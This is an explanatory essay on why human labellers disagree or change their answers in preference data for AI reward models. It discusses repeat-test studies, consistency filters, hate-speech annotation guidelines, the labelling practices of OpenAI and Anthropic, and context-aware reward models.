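Part of the disagreement came from display settings in the labelling software, which technologists could adjust. When some panel members had a frequency filter switched on and others didn't, the odds of an initial disagreement were about 1.7 times as high, and the odds that it would stay unresolved were about 2.3 times as high. Schaekermann and colleagues found this because they had logged the settings, which wouldn't appear in a dataset containing only the recordings and labels.

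The technologists' reasons were the strongest predictor of which disputes would stay unresolved. When some panel members cited slow brain waves and others didn't, the odds of an unresolved dispute were roughly 170 times as high. But this link is partly built into the rules. Each rule leads to a particular sleep stage, so someone who insists on a different stage will usually cite a different rule, and therefore different features of the recording.

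Agreement after discussion doesn't prove that the final label is right, since people may just give in. An earlier experiment with crowdworkers tests accuracy better. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had small groups discuss whether product reviews were sarcastic and whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Each worker then chose a label or marked the case "irresolvable". Discussion improved accuracy on sentences with a known answer. Reconsidering alone had no detectable effect, whether or not workers could see how others had voted, but each of these two comparison groups had only about 25 people.

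Groups were less likely to resolve a dispute if they attributed it to personal taste, a vague definition or conflicting evidence. Groups that reached agreement were more likely to be correct if members had attributed the dispute to missing context. The guidelines for the sentence task told workers not to guess at missing facts, so noticing that a fact was missing helped them choose the right label.

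Health questions have no such rule. If two physicians pictured children of different ages, they might discover the misunderstanding through discussion, but they still wouldn't know the child's age. They could agree that the advice was safe for a five-year-old and dangerous for a newborn, and still have no basis for a single grade. Reducible uncertainty therefore differs from resolvable disagreement, because reducing the uncertainty takes information from the user, while another labeller can supply the argument or observation that resolves a disagreement.

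### Collecting reasons from experts

Written reasons can help a developer tell these cases apart. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had two oncologists judge proposed treatments for 50 invented lung-cancer patients and explain every judgment. The oncologists could label a treatment supported, partially supported or unsupported, or say that there was too little information. They disagreed on 16 cases, 7 of them because of missing clinical information.

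In those seven cases, the oncologists' reasons showed that they had different standards for how much they needed to know. One followed the study's definitions, which required details of the patient's general condition and earlier treatment, while the other accepted the available genetic evidence. A clearer instruction might have settled these cases without any new facts about the patient. In three other cases, the oncologists disagreed about whether an approved drug deserved full support if it might not be the best option. The researchers deliberately weighted this small sample towards difficult cases, so it doesn't show how common each cause of disagreement is.

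Clearer instructions have limits too. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that experts in fields such as medicine and law may override or contest guidelines. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts checked the same five medical claims against the same research abstracts. Their agreement stayed low even after the researchers revised the task over several rounds of expert feedback.

The timing of the request for reasons also matters. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical experts looked for factual errors in chatbot answers, then read comments from earlier reviewers and an AI judge. Some experts who had seen no error at first changed their minds. The comments may have drawn attention to real mistakes, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive comment could also mislead. The experts said they needed to do more research in 12% of their judgments, and two experts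 reviewing the same passage still disagreed 19% of the time.

Developers should therefore collect each labeller's reason before showing them anyone else's. The technologists in the sleep study gave reasons only for disputed windows and only after seeing how their colleagues had voted, so their reasons may not explain their original choices. A short list of possible reasons makes the replies easy to compare, and a comment box lets labellers add reasons that aren't on the list. For health questions, it would be especially useful to ask which fact about the user would change the grade.

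Asking experts for their reasons is expensive. Schaekermann and colleagues paid each technologist $112.50 for about three hours' work, and they had an established rulebook to build on. A developer could save money by first seeking reasons for prompts that leave out important details, where HealthBench suggests that physicians disagree about twice as often.

The developer should also keep disagreements that discussion doesn't settle. If two physicians disagree about the drug-dose example because they pictured different people asking, recording "clinician" with one label and "parent" with the other would let a context-aware reward model learn from both.

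## Labellers who change their answer on a second showing

A written reason is only useful if the labeller had a reason when choosing. Some labellers pick an answer only because the task requires one, and their labels look the same as considered ones. The most direct way to find such labels is to show the same person the same comparison again. Borgohain and Mariathas call these repeat gradings the highest priority for future work on HealthBench.

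### From no opinion to a settled one

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers worry about how to combine people's preferences without first checking that the labels are preferences. They borrow the idea from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions had little to do with their earlier answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The person has no opinion but replies anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

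People also build preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. These constructed preferences reflect something about what a person values, but they may not carry over to another wording or setting. Stable preferences stay the same after both a delay and a rewording. Ghafouri and colleagues place all of these on a continuum, and add measurement artefacts, in which the person misread the task or the scale.

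They propose four checks:

| Check | What the labeller judges | What a changed answer may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The same item after a delay | No opinion |
| Wording | Two phrasings of one request | A preference built on the spot |
| Order | The same two answers with their positions swapped | Low effort |
| Related items | Different items that involve the same value | No settled position |

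A labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every check, even if the developer meant something else.

### The same greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people judged answers to their own prompts, they found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges with the same AI model scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person typed "Hello" on three occasions, got the same ordinary greeting back, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. They classed a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54, as a constructed preference because a reader could see it as either balanced or evasive.

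These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. They also classified the cases by content, and put greetings in the non-attitude group because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might hold about them.

PRISM wasn't designed as a repeat test either. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, people scored up to four replies together at the start of a conversation and two at each later turn, using a slider that didn't show the number. The same greeting might score 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to three better ones because the alternatives changed. A changed score also needn't flip a preference, since someone who scores both answers 30 points lower the second time still prefers the same one.

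The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs that made the same request in different words. They found three pairs, and a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. Both prompts in one pair were about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One person rated the version about "ignoring alarms" at 100 and the version about maximising power output at 0.

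A single researcher decided which pairs of questions were equivalent, and the average ratings cast some doubt on the reactor pair. Two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, so individual changes roughly cancelled out. The reactor versions averaged 79.6 and 64.7. A shift that large in one direction suggests that the wording changed whom people pictured, perhaps from a saboteur to an overambitious engineer. If so, the hidden context changed even though the labeller stayed the same.

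### What the consistency filter removed

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labellers, 18.6% of the harm verdicts in PluriHarms flipped. They also report that mean ratings moved by over 13 points out of 100. Their appendix suggests that filtering had a smaller effect.

The 13 points is the difference in average rating between the more and less consistent halves of the labellers, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To get the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five labellers and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 of the 150 prompts is 18.7%.

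Changing one verdict in nine is still a lot. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, aiming to take 64% of them from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Ordinary data would probably contain fewer prompts whose verdicts could flip so easily.

The way the researchers measured inconsistency is a bigger problem. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each labeller and theme:

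inconsistency ratio = variance of the labeller's ratings within the theme / average variance of their ratings in random sets of the same number of prompts

A ratio near 1 means that the labeller's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated prompts. But Li and colleagues wrote the prompts within a theme to range from benign to clearly harmful. A labeller who rates every self-harm prompt at 90 therefore looks more consistent than one who gives 10 to a question about prevention and 90 to a request for a method. The second labeller may have read more carefully, but the filter can't separate them from someone who answers at random.

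Filtering out inconsistent labellers also tends to remove lenient ones. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign that unstable judgment leans towards permissiveness. Alternatively, strict labellers' ratings may bunch together near 100 in the most dangerous themes, which lowers their inconsistency ratio whether or not their opinions are stable.

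Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people gave somewhat lower harm ratings, so a filter that favours strictness could give their views less weight. That effect is probably small, because labellers' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues found almost no link between traits and inconsistency. The filter would mostly remove lenient opinions, whoever held them. The researchers leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model.

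### The same pair three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a true repeat test. In it, 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same language model wrote both answers, one with access to stored facts about the person and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

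| First preference | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

This is a small test. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be ties rather than reversals.

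The labellers in this study were the users themselves, so they didn't have to guess what someone else wanted. But their circumstances could change between showings. For example, one user asked when to set aside time for a presentation due the next day, and would have to judge the answers again three days later, when the deadline had passed.

The researchers responded to the low repeat rate by testing their models only on strong preferences, which left 291 comparisons. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out any weak preference that depended on context.

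The study's main finding was that people didn't reliably prefer personalised answers. When the model was instructed to use the stored facts where appropriate, people preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other 41.9%. When it was instructed to personalise as much as possible, the split was 34.6% to 49.3%.

An existing reward model agreed with 58.8% of the strong preferences when it saw only the question and the answers, but its agreement fell to 52.9% when it also saw the stored facts. With the facts, it chose the personalised answer 81.1% of the time, compared with 45.0% for people. Adding context can therefore make a reward model worse if it hasn't learned how people want an AI system to use that context. The researchers' own model, trained on users' choices, reached 72.8% agreement.

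Experts also change their answers. For *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists from eight US states diagnosed the same slides from 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that they agreed with themselves 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% for atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells. There were more than two possible diagnoses, so 53% is better than chance. The pathologists were trained to judge these slides, so it's hard to call their diagnoses non-attitudes. A pathologist can judge a case close to the line between two diagnoses differently on different days.

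Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this kind of wavering could account for 20–40% of the variation that their analysis of physicians' grades left unexplained, a guess based on the pathology result.

### Disagreement without any difference in context

Suppose people repeat their own choice only 68% of the time. How often would two people disagree if nothing about their context differed? The calculation needs three assumptions:

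- On any given comparison, both people have the same probability, q, of choosing A.
- Each choice is independent, so nobody remembers or tries to match an earlier one.
- There are no ties.

One person's two choices match if both are A or both are B, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². Two people's choices match with the same probability, because under these assumptions a second person is no different from a second showing. So if self-agreement is 68%, two people will disagree 32% of the time even with no difference in context.

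If q is the same for every comparison, it must be 0.8, which is also the split in the drug-dose example. There, the split came from labellers who pictured different people, not from wavering. If each labeller always pictures the same person, a second showing can distinguish the two cases:

| Why A wins 80% of the time | Same person, shown twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A four times in five | 68% agree | 68% agree |
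| Four in five people always choose A, and the rest always choose B | 100% agree | 68% agree |

The 32% holds even if q varies between comparisons, as long as both people have the same q for each one. The other two assumptions matter more. If people remember their first choice and stick to it, they waver more than the 68% suggests, and disagreement without a difference in context would be higher than 32%. If some mismatches were really ties, outright disagreement would be lower.

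Two labellers typically agree about 65% of the time in preference data, so labellers changing their own answers could explain most of the disagreement. We can't conclude that it does, because the 68% comes from ten people judging answers to personal questions. A developer would need to measure both rates on the same comparisons. Any gap between the two rates would point to lasting differences between people, such as expertise or taste.

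A model can predict people's choices more accurately than people repeat them. If everyone chose A 80% of the time, a model that always predicted A would be right 80% of the time, although people would match their own earlier answers only 68% of the time. The memory study describes its model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate for strong preferences, but that repeat rate implies a ceiling on accuracy of between 74% and 85%. The ceiling is highest if people waver equally on every pair, and lowest if they choose at random on some pairs and never waver on the rest.

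### What to do with each kind of flip

A second showing reveals that a labeller has changed their mind, but not why. Someone might picture a clinician on Monday and choose the bare drug dose, then picture a parent on Thursday and choose the plain explanation. A consistency filter would count this against them, although each label is right for the person they had in mind. Asking for a short reason each time would help to separate such cases:

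| Second choice | Stated reasons | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Same | The same user or standard both times | Keep the label and record the reason as context |
| Different | A different user or setting each time | Keep both labels, each with its own context |
| Different | The same user, but a different merit of the answers | Count both as votes, which brings the scores closer together |
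| Different | None, or one that would suit either answer | Discard the labels or give them less weight |
| Different | A misread task or a wrong click | Correct the label and fix the task |

Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, but they accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning.

Random guesses do limited damage to a Bradley–Terry model. If half of the labellers toss a coin and the other half all choose A, A wins 75% of the time and its score leads by ln 3, or about 1.1. The lead is too small, but A still comes first. The order can be wrong if people without an opinion favour something irrelevant, such as the longer answer. A distributional reward model may fit the guesses by widening the spread of an answer's scores. Cautious scoring would then penalise the answer as if it were bad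 for some users, even though the guessing labellers had no preference.

People can justify choices they never made, so a labeller's stated reason may not be the real one. A developer can test the reason by adding it to the prompt. If a labeller says they pictured a parent, they should make the same choice when the prompt identifies the user as a parent.

For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They consider 15–20 repeats per person enough to measure each labeller's consistency, but that seems optimistic. With 20 repeats, a labeller whose true consistency is 68% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 85%. Pooling all 500 repeats would give the average consistency to within about 4 percentage points, which is precise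 enough to compare with how often different labellers agree.

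## A hate-speech labelling experiment with and without detailed guidelines

Repeating a comparison measures whether one labeller is consistent. Developers can also give labellers detailed rules to try to make them consistent with each other. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP, or natural language processing, is the study of how computers handle human language), tested how well this works for hate speech. Their labellers judged single posts instead of choosing between two answers, but they also had different unstated standards.

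### Three groups and the same 200 posts

The researchers took 200 Twitter posts from an older dataset in which three people had labelled each post. They used only posts on which those three people had disagreed, half with a majority for "hateful" and half with a majority against. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and divided them into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women.

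Every group labelled the same posts as hateful or not hateful, but with different instructions:

- The researchers asked the personal-judgment group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and told them to disregard what other people might think.
- They asked the guidelines group, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" They linked to detailed criteria and told this group to disregard their own feelings.
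- They asked the short-definition group the same question about criteria, but gave only a brief definition. A post had to be abusive, and it had to target a protected group, such as women, or someone for belonging to one.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa extends kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, to groups of more than two labellers:

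κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of labeller pairs who give a post the same label, averaged over all posts. Chance agreement is the share of pairs that would match if labellers assigned labels at random in the group's overall proportions.

If the percentages in the table count matching pairs in this way, chance agreement in the personal-judgment group was about 67%. That gives (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or 0.20, so the group achieved a fifth of the possible improvement over chance. The guidelines group achieved almost four-fifths.

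The short definition didn't raise agreement at all. The group that received it also didn't differ systematically from the personal-judgment group in terms of which posts divided people, so these labellers probably fell back on their own views. Asking people to be objective evidently isn't enough if the instructions leave them to decide what the words mean.

The researchers chose posts that had already divided people, so a kappa of 0.20 isn't typical of hate-speech data. That choice also makes the 0.78 achieved with the guidelines more impressive, because these posts were hard to agree on.

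### Descriptive and prescriptive labelling

Röttger and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate two ways of collecting labels. Descriptive labelling encourages people to give their own opinions, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. Prescriptive labelling asks everyone to apply the one view set out in the dataset creators' guidelines. A researcher who wants to know how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

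In a prescriptive dataset, disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear, and the dataset's creators can correct the label or rewrite the rule. In a descriptive dataset, disagreement may be a mistake or may be exactly what the creators wanted to record, and they can't tell which from the labels alone. A low kappa is therefore a warning about quality only if the creators wanted the labels to reflect one view.

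Both approaches are hard to carry out well. A descriptive dataset needs many people per item to represent a population, and one project that Röttger and colleagues describe collected labels from 641 people but for only 15 items. Guidelines can never cover every case. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them in 2021, and even legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

The researchers mainly criticise datasets that neither survey opinion properly nor apply one rule consistently, because their creators give brief instructions and then treat the resulting labels as a single standard. Many preference datasets fit this description, since their labellers work from a few general words such as "helpful" and a reward model then learns one score from their labels.

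### Who decides which reason counts

The guidelines could have produced high agreement in the group that received them without uncovering what the labellers had been disagreeing about. Imagine a post in which a gay man jokingly uses an anti-gay slur about himself. One labeller calls it hateful because of the word, and another disagrees because of who is speaking. Whoever writes the guidelines decides which reason counts, and could settle the matter with a rule that slurs are always hateful or with one that exempts people describing themselves. The two rules would give the post opposite labels, but either could produce a kappa close to 1, and neither would reveal how many labellers had been thinking about the word and how many about the speaker.

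Agreement therefore isn't evidence that the labels are correct. Röttger and colleagues reported how often labellers agreed with each other, not how often they matched an expert's reading of the guidelines. If a rule said that every post with an exclamation mark is hateful, labellers could apply it easily and would agree closely, but their labels would be worthless. Aroyo and Welty's labellers were following a rule of roughly this kind when they had to record Monica Lewinsky as being in a city she had left.

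Some datasets include only labels that passed an agreement check. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), one such dataset, tests reward models on legal questions. People with legal training wrote scoring criteria for each question, fixed rules or a language model scored the candidate answers, and a person checked each resulting preference against the same criteria. The dataset includes only the pairs on which the person and the automatic scores agreed, so its perfect agreement is a result of the filter. This procedure makes the labels easy to audit, but if the criteria left out something important, the person and the software could both miss it.

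In the drug-dose example, a developer might write the rule "Assume the user is a member of the public unless the prompt says otherwise." Suppose 96% of labellers follow it and choose B, the plain explanation. The odds are then 24 to 1, and B's score leads by ln 24, or about 3.2. Without the rule, A led by 1.39. The users haven't changed, and four in five may still be clinicians.

The rule may be a good one, but only if a parent would lose enough from reading the bare figure to make B the better single answer. The labels would be equally consistent whether or not this is true, so the developer has to find out from another source.

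A guideline holds part of the hidden context fixed, so that every labeller judges the answer for the same imagined user or by the same standard. Flips then become rare within the dataset. The guideline doesn't remove hidden context in the formal sense, because the preferred answer could still change if the developer adopted another rule. When a developer pools labels collected under two different instructions, as Anthropic did in HH-RLHF, the instruction becomes hidden context again.

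Consistent rules do help reward models in practice. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. Writing down what each preference was about before labelling helped language models label more accurately and helped the researchers separate conflicting preferences.

### Recording which guideline a labeller applied

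A prescriptive dataset usually records the label and not the rule behind it. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose guideline-centred annotation, in which labellers record the rule instead. It has two steps:

1. The labeller reads a text and selects every guideline that applies to it, without seeing the final categories.
2. The researchers convert the guidelines into categories using a fixed table. For example, a guideline about demeaning generalisations might lead to the category "sexist".

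Hiding the categories should stop labellers from choosing a label first and then finding a rule to justify it. It also lets researchers change the categories later without paying for new labels.

Ruggeri and colleagues tried this with four people and 200 sentences from news articles. One pair of labellers marked each sentence as subjective or objective in the usual way, and the other pair selected from 12 guidelines. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa.

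| | First 100 sentences | Second 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, agreement on category | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Guideline-centred, agreement on category | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Guideline-centred, agreement on guidelines | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The pair who selected guidelines chose different ones for 115 sentences but assigned the same category to 66 of them (57%). An ordinary dataset would have included those 66 agreements without the different reasons behind them. The pair using the usual method admitted that they consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences and otherwise relied on their own criteria.

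With only two people per method, the small differences in agreement on categories mean little. The difference in time is clearer. Selecting guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with about 60 for ordinary labelling.

Models can also reach the right category through the wrong rule. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a model to match social media comments to guidelines about sexism. It put 3,461 of 4,000 test comments in the right category, but selected the wrong guideline for 423 of those. Scoring by category alone would have marked those 423 as correct.

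A labeller comparing answers for a reward model could record which rule decided each comparison, such as "corrected a factual error" or "assumed a member of the public". If the developer later dropped the second rule, it would know which comparisons to label again. The record wouldn't supply the new labels, though, because it wouldn't show which answer the labeller would prefer under a different assumption. A comparison also often involves several rules that favour different answers, so the record would also need to show how the labeller weighed them.

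### How instructions shape what people write

Instructions can also influence people in unintended ways. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 language-understanding benchmarks for which crowdworkers had written questions or other examples. The instructions usually contained a few samples. On average, 73% of the samples in a benchmark's instructions shared one wording pattern, which also appeared in about 61% of what the workers wrote.

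In one benchmark, 36% of the sample questions and about 59% of the questions that workers wrote took the form "What is the name...". When the researchers collected new questions for two benchmarks without showing workers any samples, the patterns became much less common. This is good evidence that the samples caused at least some of the repetition.

Parmar and colleagues call this instruction bias. It also affected the models trained on the data. Smaller models trained on seven of the benchmarks, using only examples that followed the pattern, averaged 55.9 out of 100 on test examples with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. The gap was smaller for larger models, which averaged 54.5 and 50.

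These results concern what people write, not which of two answers they prefer. They apply most directly to datasets like HH-RLHF, whose labellers wrote their own prompts, because sample prompts could narrow the range of topics. Sample comparisons might similarly influence choices. If the longer answer were better in every sample, labellers might conclude that the developer liked length. That is plausible, but Parmar and colleagues didn't test it. It would still be worth trying their remedy of keeping a large and varied pool of samples and showing each worker a different random selection.

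### Two reward-model pipelines from 2022

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto, contrasts the nearly opposite approaches Anthropic and OpenAI took to instructing labellers in 2022.

The labelling for InstructGPT was close to prescriptive. OpenAI's researchers said they were training the model to match their own preferences. They wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When hiring labellers, they compared applicants' rankings with their own and used 75% agreement on sensitive content as a soft cut-off.

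Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Its researchers selected people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI system, and didn't filter them by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as worthwhile as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The collection stage resembled descriptive labelling, but training then combined the different interpretations into one score.

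We can't tell from the two companies' agreement rates which approach worked better, because the rates come from different pairs of people doing different tasks, and OpenAI had partly selected its labellers for agreement.

Neither company followed its approach consistently. Coyne points out that OpenAI told labellers to ensure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard to use. A labeller could reasonably have applied company policy, public opinion or their own conscience. Anthropic ran a chat channel about hard cases, which let its researchers' opinions influence judgments that were supposed to be the crowdworkers' own.

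### What OpenAI publishes now

OpenAI has since published the Model Spec, a long set of rules for its models' behaviour. When the first version came out in 2024, OpenAI intended to use it as guidelines for the researchers and "AI trainers" who work on RLHF, according to *Introducing the Model Spec*.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company writes rules instead of relying on general goals. One reason is that an AI system rarely knows the user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the answer. Specific rules make its behaviour more predictable across similar prompts. Many of these rules are defaults, the company's best guess at what to do when nobody has stated a preference. Users can override them. A default is a prescriptive answer to missing context, since OpenAI chooses what the model should assume.

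OpenAI's rules come with short examples that look much like labelled comparisons. In one, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides a plan, while the other first raises ethical questions. Labellers with different views on smoking might well disagree about which answer is better. OpenAI bases its choice on a principle about assuming good intentions, and states the reason next to the example.

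OpenAI's published rules differ from instructions to labellers. OpenAI says the rules leave out the exact training recipe, and its *Model Spec* (2025) states that the public version may not include every detail. Outsiders can therefore check what behaviour the company wants, but not what a labeller reads before choosing an answer.

The rules also keep changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in September, October and December 2025, and another in August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a further update on October 29, 2026, which covered memory and personalisation among other topics. The same comparison might favour A under one version and B under the next, so developers should record which version each label followed.

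OpenAI has also used descriptive labels to revise its prescriptive rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several contested prompts by personal preference. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

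That 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules. OpenAI notes that the rules can be read in different ways and that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the model's reading. The company adopted some of the changes the rankings suggested and set others aside after an internal review.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released reasons collected in the same study. After ranking the answers, participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The cleaned dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

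These criteria reveal conflicts that a ranking would hide. One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants rated both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone positively. A condensed version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and the four for this prompt include neither of these.

In a follow-up test with new answers, people preferred the answer that met the criteria better in slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons. Scores based on the criteria matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore predict the group's preferences better than an individual's. Participants rated the criteria after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice rather than reporting the reason for it.

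### Three roles for a labeller

How a developer should treat a flipped label depends on what it hired the labeller to do. Coyne describes three roles: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence and exercising authority. Evidence can be about a fact or about a community's views, and the two need different treatment. The table combines Coyne's recommendations with what they imply for flipped labels.

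| Labeller's role | What a flip means | How to combine the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Somebody misread the designers' standard, or the instructions left a gap | Majority vote, which the designers may overrule |
| Give evidence about a fact | Somebody is wrong or lacks information | Majority vote among people competent to judge |
| Give evidence about a community's views | Members of the community differ | Keep the share of votes for each answer |
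| Exercise authority | Representatives of the public disagree | A fair voting rule, perhaps with extra weight for minorities |

Labellers who extend the designers' judgment try to answer as the designers would. The designers can check these labellers' answers against their own and dismiss people who often differ. When a flip recurs among careful labellers, the designers can still use it to find a case their instructions didn't settle.

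Labellers who give evidence about a fact may know something the designers don't, so the designers shouldn't simply overrule them. Majority voting works well if labellers judge independently and are usually right. If each of five people is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if a subtle error leaves each person with only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time. Before counting votes, developers therefore need to choose people who can judge the question.

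When the question is what a community thinks, the developer wants to know how opinion splits. According to *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023), if three of ten labellers find a comment toxic, the training target for Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, is 0.3. A reward model can also learn from every vote. However, an AI system trained to get the highest score from the reward model will still tend to give the majority's answer, so the developer must also decide whether the minority should sometimes get a different one.

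Labellers with authority are more like a small legislature. Their votes bind the designers because of whom the labellers represent, whether or not their answer is correct. Coyne argues that this requires a random or representative group and a company that agrees to accept the result. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but a minority that loses every vote can reasonably complain, and developers may need to give such groups more weight.

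Coyne argues that labellers can have authority over the company that pays them and writes their questions, because governments also set up independent agencies and then leave them to make decisions. By that standard, participants in OpenAI's 2025 study gave evidence but did not exercise authority, since the company reviewed their preferences and decided which changes to make.

The labellers' role also determines whether kappa is a sensible measure of quality. High agreement is a reasonable goal when labellers extend one standard or report a fact. In the other two roles, a developer who removed labellers for disagreeing would discard the opinions it set out to collect.

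Coyne recommends dividing a judgment into parts and assigning a suitable role to each. Whether a drug dose is correct is a question of fact, so it calls for evidence from people with medical knowledge. Tone can be left to the designers. Political controversies may call for a representative group with the authority to decide. Separate processes would cost more, and someone would still have to choose how much each part counts toward the final score.

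The disagreement in the drug-dose example doesn't fit well into any of the roles, because labellers with the same standard, knowledge and values can still picture different users. A vote would mostly count how many labellers pictured each kind of user, and a developer could better estimate how common each kind is from usage data. The developer should first state who is asking, then combine the labels separately for each kind of user.

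## Preferences that reverse when the context is written down

Stating who is asking helps only if the reward model uses that information. A context-aware reward model receives a written context along with the prompt and the answer, so it can score the same answer differently for a clinician and a parent. In 2024, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset for training and testing such models. In this dataset, the context alone determines which answer is better.

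The economist Amartya Sen calls a value judgment basic if it should hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. Many of the judgments in preference data, perhaps most, are non-basic, because another fact about the user could reverse them.

### One prompt, two contexts

The reasonable preference reversal dataset contains more than 20,000 examples, each with a prompt, two answers, a context and a label. The examples come in pairs that share a prompt and both answers but have different contexts and opposite labels. In one pair, the user asks for a five-paragraph essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. Answer A discusses vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. Answer B discusses sales, consumer choice and supply chains.

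The dataset comes in two versions, which express the context differently:

| Version | Context in which A is better | Context in which B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The essay should use verified facts about nutrition and history | The essay should consider the economic effect on the food industry |
| Scenarios | A high-school student is writing about a food controversy for a nutrition class | A high-school student is preparing for a national business competition |

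A criterion names the quality to look for, while a scenario describes the user's situation, from which the reward model must infer what the user needs. Real hidden context is usually more like a scenario, because a labeller pictures a user, such as a parent, rather than a list of qualities. *MiCRo* (2025), a later paper that reused the dataset, reprints the criterion for a request to lay out a house in HTML and CSS. The criterion is that instructions should be clear and easy to follow, which helps to pick an answer but gives no information about the user.

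GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the contexts, answers and labels. The researchers began with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria that reasonable people might apply and a good answer to suit each. The criteria could not be direct opposites, such as brevity and detail. The model then checked its proposals, with instructions to reject doubtful ones, and followed a similar process for the scenarios. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing.

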